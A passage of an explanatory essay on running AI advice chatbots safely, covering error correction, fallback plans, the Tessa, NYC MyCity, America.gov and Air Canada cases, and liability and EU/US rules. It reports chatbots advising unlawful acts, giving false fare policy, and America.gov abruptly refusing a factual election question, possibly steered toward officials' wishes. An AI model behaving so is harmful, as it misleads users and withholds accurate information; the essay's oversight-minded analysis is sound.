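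When the assistant hands a conversation to a person, it should pass on the transcript and the facts it has collected, so that the user doesn't have to start again. If the diabetic patient writes at midnight and the nurse line doesn't open until eight, the assistant should give him a number that somebody will answer then, and tell him what to do in the meantime in words the clinic has approved.

### Correcting an answer and going back

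Once staff confirm an error, they need to find out who else received it. They can do this only if the log stores the text of each reply, the documents the assistant retrieved, and the versions of the model and prompt. If an outdated page caused the error, staff can look up every answer that used that page. They can then contact users who signed in or left an address, and publish a correction for the others. They also add the failed question to the test set so that a later version does not repeat the error unnoticed.

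Users need an easy way to report a mistake, and someone with authority to correct mistakes has to read the reports. A thumbs-down button isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the user found the answer false, unhelpful or unwelcome.

The organisation must also be able to switch back to its old scripted assistant. Staff have to keep the old script up to date, since a script that nobody has edited for a year may be as dangerous as the language model it replaces. They should practise the switch before launch and give someone on duty at night the authority to make it. If the software stores answers for reuse, they must delete the stored answers, or users may keep seeing wrong answers after the switch.

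In March 2023 NEDA told volunteers that it would close its telephone helpline, which had six paid staff and about 200 volunteers and had served nearly 70,000 people the year before. Thompson's email described a shift towards "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa". She later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions. But NEDA withdrew Tessa just as the helpline was due to end, so people lost both within days. An organisation that replaces staff with an assistant should keep enough of them to handle urgent questions until it has evidence that the assistant works in practice.

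### MyCity and America.gov

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, as part of MyCity, a project to put city services in one place. In 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that it advised people to break the law. For example, it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, according to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*.

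The city left the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a recorded discussion in which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, mentioned an airline whose chatbot had misled a customer. Kim said, "That can't happen to government." One of the city's contractors praised Kim's team for working through concerns without letting them slow the project.

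Almost two years after those tests, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut down the chatbot as he looked for savings. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that he called it "functionally unusable" and used it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He said it cost around half a million dollars. At the end of January 2026 the city had no date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), but Vice reports that Mamdani has since discontinued it.

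The city changed the chatbot's capabilities in March 2025, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, so the 2024 tests may not describe the final version. A change can make earlier evidence of failure or safety out of date. The city could have repeated the questions and published the results. The problems also went beyond the chatbot. The New York City Comptroller (2026) judged that the city, which had spent $100 million on MyCity, had managed it poorly as a whole.

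The US government launched a much larger service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It answers questions from about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages it used. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

Some of the answers from the US government's new AI chatbot changed within hours. On the first day, it replied that official assessments of the 2020 presidential election had not found enough fraud to change the outcome. The next day, it refused to answer the same question, saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still answered a question about President Trump's claims on inflation.

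The refusals didn't reach everybody. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got one at about 9:15 on the second morning, while a colleague in Arkansas got an answer. By the time her article appeared that day, she was getting answers again too. A former government technology official, David Nesting, suggested three innocent explanations to her:

- The question may be close to the limit of what the model considers too political, so that chance decides whether it answers.
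- Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently.
- Some users may have received stored answers, which the site can reuse for up to two hours.

Someone may also have changed the instructions. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, told Lotz that the system's safeguards could be steering answers towards what the president wants. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, did not immediately answer questions about the site's safeguards, and the White House said only that it would continue to update the site. A public record of each change, with its date and purpose, would at least have shown whether anyone edited the instructions that night.

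These questions were about politics, but the same thing could happen with a question about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. If two models share the work, both need testing. Because the assistant draws on 29,000 sites, its answers can also change when another agency edits a page, even if nobody changes the assistant itself.

The day after the launch, Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She had asked the chatbot 37 questions, on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found both right and wrong answers. Outside tests like this are a valuable check on a service that publishes so little about itself. But 37 questions can't show that an assistant is safe. Even if every answer had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as 8%, and the chatbot's political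 answers were changing on the same day.

For now, America.gov only gives information. In 2027 it is due to let people apply for services such as Medicare and passports. If the assistant gives a wrong answer about a form, the user may notice before sending the form, but one that the assistant fills in wrongly may go straight to the agency. Tests of the current version therefore will not show how safe the next one is.

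### Who pays for a wrong answer

The airline that Kim mentioned was Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, because Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. The reply linked to the page with the correct policy.

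In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal replied that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the words come from a static page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

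That last point matters to any organisation that relies on links to protect itself. The ruling does not depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained, so the same reasoning would apply to a scripted assistant. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence in its defence.

A US court later gave more weight to warnings. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company, noting that ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and that he had not believed the claim. An organisation advising on its own rules probably can't count on the same result, because people have good reason to believe an airline about its fares, and believing it is what causes their loss.

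People who rely on a government's advice may have less protection. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that wrong advice from an official could not entitle him to money that the law did not allow. The same principle would presumably apply to wrong advice from a chatbot. Where users bear the losses from an agency's mistakes, the agency has a stronger duty, at least morally, to find and correct them.

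A contract can divide the cost of errors between an organisation and its supplier, but it won't usually stop an injured user from suing the organisation. The dispute over Tessa suggests that the contract should require the supplier to give written notice of every change, allow time for testing and keep the old version available. The supplier should also hand over logs on request and report any serious error it finds in the same product elsewhere.

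### Duties under EU and US law

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An organisation that has an assistant built and offers it under its own name generally counts as the provider.

Much heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, systems that triage emergency patients, and many medical devices. An assistant that only explains the rules on benefits probably isn't high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and monitor the system in use. Organisations that use one must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Anyone who substantially modifies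 a high-risk system can become subject to the provider's duties, so a company that made a change like the one to Tessa could become responsible for the whole system.

The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them. The monitoring is worth doing before the law requires it.

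A separate EU law on defective products covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. The law does not cover purely financial losses, so it could help a patient injured by a faulty dosing program but not a taxpayer who misses a refund.

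In the United States, software that recommends treatment can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but only if it is for health professionals who can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the restriction to professionals remains because it is in the statute. An assistant that tells a patient how much insulin to inject therefore doesn't qualify. A chatbot that explains how to store insulin probably isn't a device, so adding one feature, such as dosing advice, can bring an unregulated assistant under the FDA's rules.

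The FDA also generally requires a manufacturer to get new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to instead ask the FDA to approve a plan in advance, setting out which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application. Few advice services are medical devices, but any organisation could ask its supplier for a plan like this before signing the contract.
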